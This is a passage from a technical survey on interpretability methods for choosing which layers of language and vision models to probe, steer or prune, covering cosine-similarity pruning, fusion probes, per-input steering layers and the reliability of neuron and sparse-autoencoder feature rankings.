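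Cosine similarity is a cheaper measure of importance, and people have used it to decide which layers to delete from a model. It scores a layer by how much it turns the state:

$$c_\ell = 1 - \frac{h_{\ell-1}^\top h_\ell}{\|h_{\ell-1}\|\,\|h_\ell\|},$$

averaged over tokens. By this score, layer 16 of OLMo looks unimportant, although removing it is disastrous. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that such a mismatch can be as bad as possible. For any dataset, one can construct a transformer with perfect accuracy in which the layer with the smallest score is indispensable, and removing it brings accuracy down to zero. In their construction, the layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify, while other layers make large changes in coordinates that don't affect the answer.

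They then ranked 28 middle layers of Mistral, Pythia and OLMo for each of ten datasets, once by cosine similarity and once by the accuracy lost when a layer was removed. Cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, which is hardly better than the 96.4% expected from a random order, although an exact match among 28 ranks is a very strict requirement. The errors were substantial in 53.6% of cases. The correlation between the two measures had a strength of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo.

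Llama-3-8B averaged 70.0% over eight tests before Hinostroza and colleagues deleted a quarter of it. It averaged 67.5% afterwards when they chose the parts to delete by loss of accuracy on each task's training data, and 59.5% when they chose by cosine similarity. Choosing by loss of accuracy took 4.6 hours on average, compared with less than nine minutes for cosine similarity.

### Objections to causal tests

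Patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts. With France and Italy, it can locate the information about the country, but not the information that the question is about a capital, which the model needs just as much but which both prompts share. Replacing "capital" with "currency" in one of the prompts would reveal that information, possibly at other layers. The best layer for one contrast may therefore not be the best for another, and a researcher who wants to make a more general claim has to try several contrasts. Defenders of patching can reply that a probe depends on its labels in the same way.

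A more serious objection is that interventions can put a model into states that never occur in normal use. Skipping a layer gives the next one an input unlike those it saw in training, so accuracy may fall even if the skipped layer contributed little to the task. Hinostroza and colleagues found that brief fine-tuning after deletion largely removes the differences between methods for choosing which layers to delete. Even deleting a random quarter of the layers was competitive after fine-tuning. This suggests that much of the initial damage came from unfamiliar inputs to the remaining layers, though fine-tuning could also have taught those layers to do what the deleted ones did.

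Controls can partly answer this objection. Zhang and colleagues removed random directions from Chameleon-7B's first eight layers, scaling each removal to change the states as much as removing the real direction did. Removing the real direction harmed navigation 15.2 points more than logic. For the 20 random directions, the difference averaged −1.9 points, and none matched the real effect. A general disturbance of that size therefore doesn't explain the result. For patching, Nadaf's software can flag patched states that are far from those in ordinary text.

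Finally, a small effect does not prove that a layer is unimportant, because another layer may supply the same information. If layers 12 and 18 both write the country's capital into the residual stream, removing either one doesn't change the answer. Each layer therefore scores zero, even though the model fails when both are removed. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer could raise or lower the importance of another. Removing layers together would account for this, but 32 layers have more than four billion possible combinations. The researchers instead removed the least important layer, scored the remaining ones again and repeated. They acknowledge that a search able to reverse earlier removals might find better combinations.

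## The view that no single layer holds the information

Layer sweeps, counts of top-ranked units and patching experiments usually end with the choice of one layer. The objection is that useful information is spread across layers, so keeping only one discards some of it. This could be true in two ways. Layers may complement each other, in which case a probe that reads several of them should outperform a probe on the best one. Or the information for each input may be in a single layer, but that layer varies between inputs, in which case any fixed layer will be wrong for many of them.

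### Fusing layers with attention

The mixing probe of Tenney and colleagues gave each layer of BERT one weight, the same for every sentence. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, let the weights depend on the input. They worked with vision transformers. From each layer they took the state of the CLS token, which summarises the image, and the average state of the patch tokens, so a 12-layer model supplies 24 vectors $x_1, \dots, x_{24}$. An attention step then combines these vectors:

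$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q^\top k_i / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad h_{\text{fused}} = \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where $k_j = W_k x_j$, $v_j = W_v x_j$ and $d$ is the length of $k_j$. If three vectors had scores $q^\top k_j/\sqrt{d}$ of 2, 1 and 0, their weights $a_j$ would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The query $q$ is the same for every image, but the keys $k_j$ are not, so the weights can change from image to image. Training adjusts $q$, $W_k$, $W_v$ and a linear classifier on top, all to reduce the classification error, while the vision model stays frozen. A layer gains weight only if that helps the classifier. (The full probe runs 24 such steps in parallel and joins their outputs.)

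They tested nine models on 20 datasets. Compared with a linear probe on the last layer's CLS token, fusion raised accuracy by 5.54 percentage points on average. They also tried attention on the last layer alone, either over its two summary vectors or over all its tokens:

| Dataset | Last layer, CLS token (%) | Gain: last layer, two vectors | Gain: last layer, all tokens | Gain: all layers, two vectors each |
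|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 96.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 93.9 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Diabetic Retinopathy (eye scans) | 45.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 59.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 71.5 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 13.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.1 | 7.4 | 30.3 | 27.3 |
| Average of all 20 | 75.7 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

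The headline gain is weaker evidence about depth because reading all the tokens of the last layer alone gained 5.3 points on average, almost as much as reading summaries of every layer. Much of what the baseline missed was therefore still in the last layer, at other positions. But fusion was more consistent, improving the average score on every dataset, while the all-token probe did slightly worse than the baseline on three.

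A smaller experiment on four of the datasets gives better evidence for depth. A probe with access to all tokens of layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 outperformed both the all-token probe on the last layer and the fusion of summaries. On the same four datasets, Ciernik and colleagues compared fusion with probes on each single layer, the comparison most relevant to choosing a layer. Fusion often outperformed the best single layer, even when the single-layer probe had access to all tokens. On traffic signs it did worse than a single shallow layer, probably because averaging over patches blurs the small details that distinguish signs.

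The attention weights were concentrated on the last layers for everyday photographs, but shifted towards the patch averages of middle layers for satellite images and facial expressions. The pattern depended more on the dataset than on the size of the model.

The method applies directly to language models because it needs only one or two vectors per layer, such as the last token's state and the average over tokens, but the depths and the size of the gain don't carry over. In Skean and colleagues' tests, language models peaked earlier than most image transformers. A last-layer baseline is therefore likely to be weaker in a language model, and beating it would be less evidence that several layers are needed.

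### Choosing a small set of layers

*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* includes tests on text. Its method, LOES, selects three or four layers and gives a linear probe their vectors side by side. It starts with the layer from which ridge regression predicts the labels best, with a bonus for layers whose variance is spread evenly over many directions. (The method is called spectral because it measures this evenness from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.) It then removes from every other layer whatever the selected layers can already predict:

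$$\tilde{X}_\ell = X_\ell - X_S (X_S^\top X_S + \varepsilon I)^{-1} X_S^\top X_\ell.$$

Here $X_\ell$ holds the states of all examples at layer $\ell$, $X_S$ holds those of the selected layers, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If layer 20 is nearly a linear copy of layer 19 and the method has already picked layer 19, $\tilde{X}_{20}$ is close to zero and layer 20 has little to offer. The method fits the remaining candidates to the part of the labels that the selected layers still get wrong, and adds the layer with the best score:

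$$\text{Score}(\ell) = \text{Loss}_\ell + \alpha\,(1 - \text{Iso}_\ell) + \gamma\,\text{Red}_\ell - \eta\,\text{Tri}_\ell.$$

Lower scores are better. $\text{Iso}$ measures how evenly the variance is spread, $\text{Red}$ measures how similar a layer is to those already selected, and $\text{Tri}$ measures how far apart the classes are.

Part of the paper's evidence against naive averaging comes from a test of DINOv2, a vision model, on photographs of cars. A learned weighted sum of all layers scored 49.6%, hardly better than the last layer's 49.4%, while LOES scored 60.1% with three layers. Interference between layers summed into one vector explains at most part of the gap, because concatenating the last three layers, which keeps them separate, scored only 50.1%.

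On text, the choice of layers mattered much less. These are the accuracies for ModernBERT, a 22-layer encoder, on two tasks that sort requests to a digital assistant:

| Input to the probe | MTOP (%) | Massive Scenario (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 78.1 | 62.8 |
| Last four layers | 79.2 | 63.4 |
| Four layers chosen by curvature | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| Four random layers | 93.9 | 77.5 |
| Four layers with the best individual probes | 94.6 | 78.8 |
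| Four layers chosen by LOES | 94.5 | 78.5 |

Four random layers gave more than 90% of LOES's improvement over the last layer alone. Picking the four layers with the best individual probes did marginally better than LOES, but training those probes took 14 minutes, compared with five seconds for LOES. Selecting layers by curvature, a label-free criterion that some detectors use, did worse than using the last layer alone.

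Random layers could do well because the information is spread over depth, so that any broad sample collects it, or because many single layers are good and the last few are bad. If half of the 22 layers were good enough on their own, four random ones would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The comparisons in the table don't include the best single layer, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. Part of the gap may also be due to speed of learning, since the probes trained for only 15 passes over the data and the paper reports that they converge faster with the selected layers.

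### A different layer for each input

Steering can directly test whether different inputs need different layers, because one can try every layer on every input. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) did this with 13 sets of two-option questions, each about a trait or a risky behaviour. They added a steering vector at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, recorded the log-probability of the target answer minus that of the other answer, and fitted a line to this difference against strength. The slope is the input's "steerability". If the difference rises steadily from −1 to 2 over that range of strengths, steerability is 1.

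In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the best layer for an input was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer. In the 40-layer Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, the average distance was 6.5. Steering each input at its own best layer would have raised steerability by 55% and 86%, respectively. These are upper bounds, and part of each gain comes simply from taking a maximum. The highest of 32 values can't be lower than the value at a layer fixed in advance, and it would usually be higher even if the differences between inputs followed no pattern.

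Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from an embedding of the prompt. With standard steering vectors, this raised average steerability on new questions from 1.259 to 1.502 in Llama (19%) and from 1.493 to 1.675 in Qwen (12%). With vectors that also varied with the input, the gains were 13% and 10%. So the best layer follows a partly predictable pattern, but the network achieved only about a third of the possible gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen.

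Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, extended the idea to several layers. They gave two 32-layer models yes/no statements about six traits. For every test input, they tried steering all 4,960 sets of three layers to find the largest possible increase in the probability of the target answer. They then trained a network to rank the layers from the prompt alone. They also added a control that changes the interpretation of the results, using only two fixed sets of layers, one for inputs where the target answer was predicted to be "yes" and one for "no".

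These are the average increases in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. They leave out inputs on which the model already gave that answer a probability of at least 99%:

| How the three layers are chosen | Llama-3-8B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set per trait | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Two fixed sets per trait, by predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Predicted separately for each input | 30.3 | 15.3 |
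| Best set for each input, found by exhaustive search | 32.5 | 21.7 |

Averaged over the traits, the ranking network achieved 93% of the gain from exhaustive search on Llama and 66% on Aya. The two fixed sets did about as well on Llama and clearly better on Aya. When both methods could also choose how many layers to steer, the fixed sets matched or beat the network in 19 of 24 comparisons. Much of the apparent variation in the best layer from input to input is therefore a difference between two kinds of input.

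The best layers can differ even between inputs with the same target answer. In the twelve cases that Nelwan and Wicaksono tested, an input's own best layers worked better than those of another input with the same target answer. These differences are hard to exploit, perhaps because the layers are partly interchangeable. The effective layers lie in a middle band where the steering vectors point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. The third layer in a set was also often unnecessary, since a third of Llama's best sets and 61% of Aya's included a bottom layer that had almost no effect.

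### Evidence that features stay at one layer

Autoencoders trained on many layers give some support to the opposite view, that information is located at a specific layer. Lawson and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the states of all layers, so the same feature can be active at any layer. They expected a feature to stay active once it appeared, because the residual stream preserves what earlier layers write. On a given token, however, most features were active mainly at one layer.

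To quantify this, they treated a feature's activations on a token as a distribution over layers and computed its variance. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 4 on one token and only at layer 10 on another, equally strongly. The variance is zero for each token but 9 for the two together. In the Pythia models, over 10 million tokens, a feature's variance on a single token was only about 1–10% of its variance over all tokens. Its variance over all tokens was large, at 54–88% of the variance for all features combined. A typical feature is therefore active at one layer at a time, but the layer changes from token to token.

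The information may still be present after that layer. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 largest entries for each state, so a feature may drop out because others are now larger, even though a probe could still read it.

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, found features that were more settled. For each token, their method selects one state from layers 3 to 11 of the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and it trains a single autoencoder on the selected states. The score of layer $\ell$ is

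$$s_\ell = \nabla_{h_\ell} J \cdot h_\ell,$$

where $J$ is the log-probability of the next token. This is a gradient estimate of how much $J$ would fall if one set the state to zero, and the method selects the layer with the highest score.

The selected states came from all nine layers, with 17.8% from layer 11, 15.4% from layer 3, and about 8–10% from each layer in between. Yet in a sample of 100 features, 87 had all their selected states in one layer, and 95 had at least 80% in one layer.

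The method makes such a result more likely because it picks one layer per token, so it cannot find a feature that is active at several layers on the same token. Different layers also represent things in partly different directions, so the autoencoder may learn separate features for the same concept at, say, layers 3 and 11. Each feature would then have a fixed layer even though the concept is represented at both.

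The paper also gives evidence for choosing the layer token by token. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the selected states with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's next-token loss fell by 0.20. An ordinary autoencoder on layer 11 raised the loss by 0.10. The improvement did not depend on knowing the true next token, since it remained when they selected layers by the model's own top prediction instead.

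### How both can be true

A feature can be concentrated in one layer even if the information for a task is not, because a task uses many features. Zeng and colleagues describe a feature that responds to evaluative words such as "positive" and "adverse", and its strongest activations all came from layer 11. The strongest activations came from layer 6 for a feature that responds to "but" and "however", and from layer 3 for one that responds to comparisons such as "than". A classifier of film reviews could use all three on a sentence like "The acting was better than the plot, but the overall effect was positive." A mix of features from different layers would also explain why BERT's top neurons for parts of speech came from every layer.

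The classifier may not need all three layers. If the residual stream at layer 11 still carries the contrast and the comparison in readable form, a probe there can use everything, and adding layers 3 and 6 gains nothing. Fusion helps only to the extent that later layers have overwritten the earlier information or made it harder to read. The layer where a feature is most active is therefore weak evidence about how many layers a detector should read.

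### When fusion is worth its cost

A deployed chatbot computes all its layers anyway, so a monitor that reads three more vectors adds little computation. If someone uses a model only to produce embeddings, including a late layer adds more, because the model can no longer stop early.

Combining layers also requires a larger probe. For a two-class task on a 12-layer vision model, Ciernik and colleagues' fusion probe has 4.7 million parameters, about 5% of the number in the model, compared with 1,538 for a linear probe on one layer. The extra capacity can cause overfitting, even with plenty of data. On PCAM, which has 262,144 training images of tissue in which the relevant region is small, attention over all layers gained 2.9 points, while a linear probe on the same vectors, concatenated, gained 5.3. On two sets of everyday images where the baseline already exceeded 96%, attention gained less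 than a point.

Fusion is therefore most promising when labels are plentiful and even the best single layer leaves many errors. That layer, read at the same token positions, is the sensible baseline. Training a linear probe on three or four well-spaced layers together is a next step that takes little compute, and the ModernBERT results suggest that the exact choice of layers may not matter much.

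### Why fusion weights do not locate information

A map of the learned weights can misrepresent where the information is. Suppose layers 10 and 11 had identical states. Any division of weight between them would give the same predictions, so training could settle on 0.9 and 0.1 as easily as on 0.5 and 0.5. Nearly identical layers, which are common in large models, leave the division almost as arbitrary. Ciernik and colleagues scale all vectors to the same length, which removes one distortion, but the matrix $W_v$ can still shrink or enlarge a layer's contribution after the weights are set. Their maps also average over images and all attention heads.

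Learned weights depend on the training objective too. Zeng and colleagues compared their method, which selects layers by their effect on the next token, with RouteSAE, an earlier autoencoder that learns which layer to read for each token. On the same model and candidate layers, RouteSAE chose layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens, while their method spread its choices over all nine layers. According to Zeng and colleagues, RouteSAE favored layer 3 because its selector is trained to make reconstruction easy, and that layer was the easiest to reconstruct.

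A better test is to leave a layer out, retrain the probe and measure how much accuracy falls. A large drop shows that that kind of probe cannot get the same information from the other layers. If accuracy doesn't fall, the layer was redundant, even if it had a large weight.

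## Whether the rankings put the right neurons and features on top

Errors in a ranking carry over to the per-layer counts based on it. If many of a model's 400 top-ranked neurons have little to do with the task, counting them by layer mostly shows where irrelevant neurons are. Researchers usually check a ranking by training a probe on the top-ranked neurons alone and measuring its accuracy. Durrani and colleagues did this with the same kind of probe that had produced their ranking. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) identified two problems with this practice. High accuracy may be due to the probe instead of the ranking, and the neurons that encode a property may not be the ones the model uses.

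### Three rankings of the same neurons

Antverg and Belinkov worked mainly with multilingual BERT, which has 12 layers of 768 neurons. They covered nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, gender and number, though not every attribute in every language. They tested layers 2, 7 and 12, which gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. For each combination, they ranked that layer's neurons in three ways.

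The linear ranking comes from a linear probe and sorts neurons by their average absolute weight over the attribute's possible values, such as past and present. The Gaussian ranking comes from a probe that assumes activations follow a bell curve. It starts with the neuron that predicts the attribute best on its own, adds the neuron that improves the prediction most, and continues one neuron at a time. The third ranking needs no probe. It takes the mean activation $q_u(z)$ of neuron $u$ over all words with the value $z$, and adds up the differences between values:

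$$r_u = \sum_{z,z'} \left|q_u(z) - q_u(z')\right|.$$

For an attribute with two values, this gives the same order as the difference in class means. Finding the best set of neurons is computationally intractable, so all three rankings are approximations.

Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 neurons of each ranking. Even random lists overlap somewhat. Each of the 100 neurons in one random list has a probability of 100/768 of appearing in another, so the expected overlap is

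$$100 \times \frac{100}{768} \approx 13.$$

Three random lists of 100 neurons out of 768 would have $100 \times (100/768)^2$, or about 1.7, neurons in common on average. The three rankings shared more than this in all 156 combinations, and the linear and difference-in-means rankings usually agreed most. The difference-in-means ranking was also fairly consistent across languages. At layer 7, its top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common. The Gaussian ranking was rarely this consistent.

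The same calculation works for lists drawn from a whole model. The two lists of language-specific neurons for Llama-3.1-8B shared 989 neurons, whereas random lists of the same lengths would share about 30.

### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

To separate the effect of the probe from that of the ranking, Antverg and Belinkov tested both probes with seven neuron orders: the three rankings, their reverses, and a random order. They gave each probe only the first $k$ neurons of an order, for values of $k$ up to 150.

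In almost half of the 156 combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own best neurons, and sometimes the linear probe beat the Gaussian probe in the same way. Judging these rankings by accuracy alone could therefore favor a deliberately bad one.

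The Gaussian probe did well partly by memorising. Beyond a certain number of neurons, its selectivity was lower than the linear probe's in every combination. Memorising helps most with parts of speech, because function words such as pronouns and determiners form small, fixed sets. The Gaussian probe did badly where few of the informative neurons followed a bell curve, and it was sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common value.

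A probe's own ranking may not be the best one for that probe. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate on the Gaussian ranking's top neurons than on the top neurons from its own ranking, though its own ranking was better with larger sets. A count that uses probe weights and a small $k$ therefore relies on the part of the ranking where probe weights are least reliable.

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), Fan, Dalvi and colleagues showed that a probe's accuracy can reveal little about a ranking. They trained probes on a limited number of BERT's neurons to distinguish words with a given part of speech from other words. The average accuracy was 92% with 100 random neurons and 95–98% with the top 100 neurons from four rankings. With 30 neurons the gap was wider, at 81% against 91–95%.

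Fan and colleagues proposed scoring each ranking by how well it agrees with other rankings, and the difference in means scored highest. But agreement is weak evidence of correctness. As they acknowledge, several similar methods can outscore a better one because they agree with each other. All the methods they compared are also designed to find neurons that encode a property, so their agreement doesn't show whether the model uses those neurons.

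### Neurons that the model uses

Antverg and Belinkov tested for use by changing the top-ranked neurons while the model ran and checking which word it then predicted. Setting neurons to zero was uninformative. In most cases they could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200–300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the output. They therefore moved each selected neuron towards its average for a different value of the attribute:

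$$h_u \leftarrow h_u + \alpha_u \left[q_u(z') - q_u(z)\right],$$

where $\alpha_u$ falls from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. The intervention succeeds if it changes only the attribute. For tense, turning "makes" into "made" counts as a success, but turning it into "prepared" does not. When they changed 50 neurons for Spanish gender at layer 2, chosen by difference in means, 37% of predictions were successes. Zeroing the same number of neurons produced none.

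These are the success rates in multilingual BERT, averaged over eight pairs of language and attribute in English, Spanish and French. Each rate comes from the point at which changing more neurons stopped helping much:

| Ranking | Layer 2 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 25% | 21% | 30% |
| Linear probe weights | 21% | 20% | 22% |
| Gaussian | 14% | 18% | 15% |

The difference-in-means ranking had the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 cases, although it usually did worse than the other two on probe accuracy. The Gaussian ranking, which had done best with small sets of neurons in the probing tests, did worst on success rate. So the neurons that best let a probe read an attribute are not necessarily the ones the model relies on.

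The evidence that difference in means is the best way to find used neurons is weaker. The intervention shifts each neuron by the difference between its class means, and this ranking puts the neurons with the largest differences first, so it tends to produce larger changes for the same number of neurons. The ranking also caused more errors unrelated to the attribute. Its advantage largely disappeared in XLM-R, another multilingual model, where it was best in 11 of 24 cases, the linear ranking was best in 8, and the two tied in 5. However, it led in most tests on three models trained on a single language.

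### The same problems with autoencoder features

Using features from sparse autoencoders has not solved either problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple example of a value that predicts a model's output without affecting it. Suppose two coordinates of a state always have the same value, and the model's output depends only on the second. A probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but changing the first alone has no effect. More ordinary text wouldn't reveal this, because the two coordinates would still always match.

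Guo and colleagues proved more generally that scores computed from activations and outputs on ordinary text cannot always determine the effect of an intervention, because the intervention may move the state in a direction in which the activations never varied on that text. Gradients, which attribution patching uses, supply the missing information.

They tested this on four models, with an autoencoder at one layer of each. When they switched off single features, gradients correctly predicted whether the model's score for the answer would rise or fall in 91–97% of the cases where it changed. Predictions based on a linear probe were right in only 17–35% of those cases. The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because it read only the final token, where many of the features were never active, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

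In an illustrative example chosen afterwards, Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%.

Top-ranked features can also encode something simpler than the intended property. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ranked features by how much more strongly they activated on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. Their score was Cohen's $d$, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

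$$d_u = \frac{\bar{a}_u^{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_u^{\text{other}}}{s_u}.$$

They took the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words or phrases most associated with each feature into ordinary text. This alone significantly raised the activation of 45–90% of the features. For 248 of the remaining features, they had a language model search for counterexamples, and it found ordinary text that activated each feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not.

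None of the 248 features met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. The definition is strict, and a search with up to ten rounds of attempts might rule out many useful features. The test with inserted words is more modest, and it implies that a count of these top-ranked features would largely show where the model detects phrases such as "Let's break down", which may not be where it reasons.

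Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) question whether the $k$ highest-scoring features form the best set in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They steered Gemma-2-2B with 100 features at a time, keeping the top 50 and drawing the other 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 sets they drew this way steered the model better than the top 100.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. About half of the randomly drawn features would have been in the top 100 anyway, so a typical set replaced about 25 features. With 32 attempts, a few sets could beat the top 100 even if the ranking were fairly good. Liu and colleagues' proposed selection method provides better evidence. It combines high-ranked features with others that have similar directions, and it raised the success rate at making text less toxic by 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points over the top $k$. They attribute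 this to feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides one concept among several similar features, some of which score low although they are useful for steering.

### A score can work better at some depths than at others

Ranking errors distort a per-layer count most when they are more common in some layers than in others. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, directly tested two rankings at three depths of Gemma 2 9B Instruct, one by a feature's average activation and the other by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output. They gave the model reading-comprehension questions that it could answer correctly, removed about 50 features with either the highest or the lowest scores among the relevant ones, and measured how many answers remained exactly right.

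| Layer | Activation: top removed | Activation: bottom removed | Gradient: top removed | Gradient: bottom removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 53.4% | 98.4% | 30.6% | 98.2% |
| 20 | 73.8% | 96.1% | 9.1% | 96.8% |
| 31 | 69.5% | 96.7% | 6.5% | 96.7% |

When features were ranked by activation, the gap between removing the bottom and the top features was 45 points at layer 9, 22 at layer 20 and 27 at layer 31. Activation separated influential features from those with little effect less well in the two later layers. Those layers did contain influential features, since the gap for the gradient score grew from 68 points to 90. In a single activation ranking of all three layers' features, a high rank would be stronger evidence of influence for a feature from layer 9 than for one from layer 31.

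At layer 9, 18% of the top features by activation were also among the top features by gradient. That is below chance if each top set was about 51 features drawn from the same 103 active ones, which would give an expected overlap of about half, but above chance if both sets were drawn from the whole dictionary of 131,000, which would give almost none.

Two scores can be highest at opposite ends of a model. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. They used the logit lens to find the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the model became to produce one of the 20.

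In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and few features scored high on both. A count based on the input score would therefore tend to favour an early layer, and a count based on the output score a late one. In the layers between, both scores were low, but features there may still be relevant, because a feature for an abstract property may have no particular tokens associated with it.

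Other rankings also vary with depth. In Fan and colleagues' tests of BERT, the agreement score for the elastic-net ranking, the kind Durrani and colleagues used for their counts, fell from 0.54 at layer 6 to 0.39 at layer 12. The score for the difference in means fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to strong correlations between neurons in the last layer. In Ma and colleagues' tests of Gemma-3-12B on mathematics problems, inserted words activated 79 of the top 100 features at layer 17, 45 at layer 22 and 75 at layer 27. In the smaller Gemma-3-4B, the number was 89 or 90 at each of these layers, so the variation with depth depends on the model.

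### Why the rankings are still better than chance

A defender of counting can reply that these rankings are imperfect but far from arbitrary. Over the 156 combinations taken together, each of Antverg and Belinkov's probes was significantly more accurate with the ranking in its proper order than in random order, and significantly more accurate in random order than in reverse. When they shifted neurons towards another value of the attribute, the proper order worked best in every case, and the reversed order had no effect on the output.

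The evidence from features is similar. When Shu and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked features, at least 96% of answers stayed intact. When Liu and colleagues combined high-ranked features with random ones from a larger pool, the success rate on the toxicity task was 0.8 to 5.1 points lower than with the top $k$ features, for all four scores they tried. So the ranking was useful, even though a better selection existed.

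This reply is convincing for someone who wants a set of relevant units, since a list can be useful even if some of its entries are wrong. But a comparison of layers can fail if the share of wrong entries differs between them. Suppose 40 of a model's top 100 features are in layer 9 and 60 are in layer 31. If half of those in each layer are relevant, the counts become 20 and 30, and layer 31 still has more. If 80% are relevant in layer 9 but only 40% in layer 31, the counts become 32 and 24, and layer 9 has more. The ranking would then lead to the wrong choice, even if it is much better than random in both layers.

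Most of the successes above also come from ranking units within a single layer, so they don't test whether scores are comparable across layers, which they must be for a per-layer count to be valid.

### How to test a ranking before counting with it

The right test depends on what the count is for. If the goal is to find where a property can be read, researchers should train a different kind of probe from the one that produced the ranking, compare the top-ranked units with random units from the same layer, and report selectivity as well as accuracy. If the goal is to find where the model uses the property, they need an intervention:

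1. Rank the units on one set of texts and keep another set for testing.
2. At every layer, change the top-ranked units, the same number of random units and the same number of bottom-ranked units.
3. Keep the overall size of the change equal across the three groups, so that a ranking doesn't win by selecting units with large values.
4. Measure the effect on the task and on unrelated behaviour.
5. Check whether top-ranked units from different layers are about equally likely to have an effect.

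Counting requires the fifth step, but ordinary tests of a ranking leave it out. Guo and colleagues carried out much of the rest. They selected up to ten features per task using some prompts, then switched them off on other prompts. For every model and task, sets selected by gradients had larger effects than sets selected by correlation, rank tests or probe weights, even after adjusting for the size of the change. They also had larger effects than sets selected by difference in means in most cases. The experiment covered only one layer per model, so it cannot show whether any of these scores is equally reliable at every depth.

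With autoencoders, repeating the ranking on a second one trained from a different random seed also helps show whether the ranking is stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that an average of 93% of features matched between retrained copies of a small autoencoder, but cites about 30% for large ones. Stability alone is not enough, since *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) found that a ranking by mean activation can be almost perfectly reproducible and still miss the neurons that matter.

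Sensible descriptions of the top features are also not enough to show that the ranking is right. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared 90 autoencoders and found a weak rank correlation, about 0.30, between how interpretable their features were and how well those features steered the model. Among features selected for their effect on the next token, the correlation was about zero.

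## Whether a count of top-ranked units measures a layer's information

Counting the top-ranked units in each layer can identify the wrong layer even if every unit's score is correct. The usable information in a layer depends on what a probe can get from all its units together, but the count only measures how many units pass a cut-off individually.

### Many weak units against one strong one

A common score for a single feature is the AUROC. It is the probability that a random text with the property activates the feature more strongly than a random text without it, with ties counting as half. A useless feature has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

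Suppose layer A has one feature with an AUROC of 0.99. Layer B has 30 features with an AUROC of 0.80, all near-copies of one another, and every other feature in the model scores lower. Layer B then has 30 of the top 31 features. But a probe on layer A reaches 0.99 with a single feature, and a probe that already uses one of layer B's features gains very little from adding the other 29.

How much layer B gains from its extra features depends on how far their errors overlap. Assume that each feature is the signal plus normally distributed noise, and let $d$ be the gap between the two class means, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Then

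$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to $d = 1.19$ and one of 0.99 to $d = 3.29$. If the noise in any two of $n$ such features has correlation $\rho$, the best linear probe is a simple average, and its gap is

$$d_n = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}.$$

For the 30 features in layer B, this gives:

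| Correlation of the noise | AUROC of a probe on all 30 features |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.80 |

The count is 30 to 1 in every row. Layer B is better than layer A only if the errors of layer B's features are almost unrelated to each other, and the count doesn't measure whether they are.

### Counting features in a board-game model

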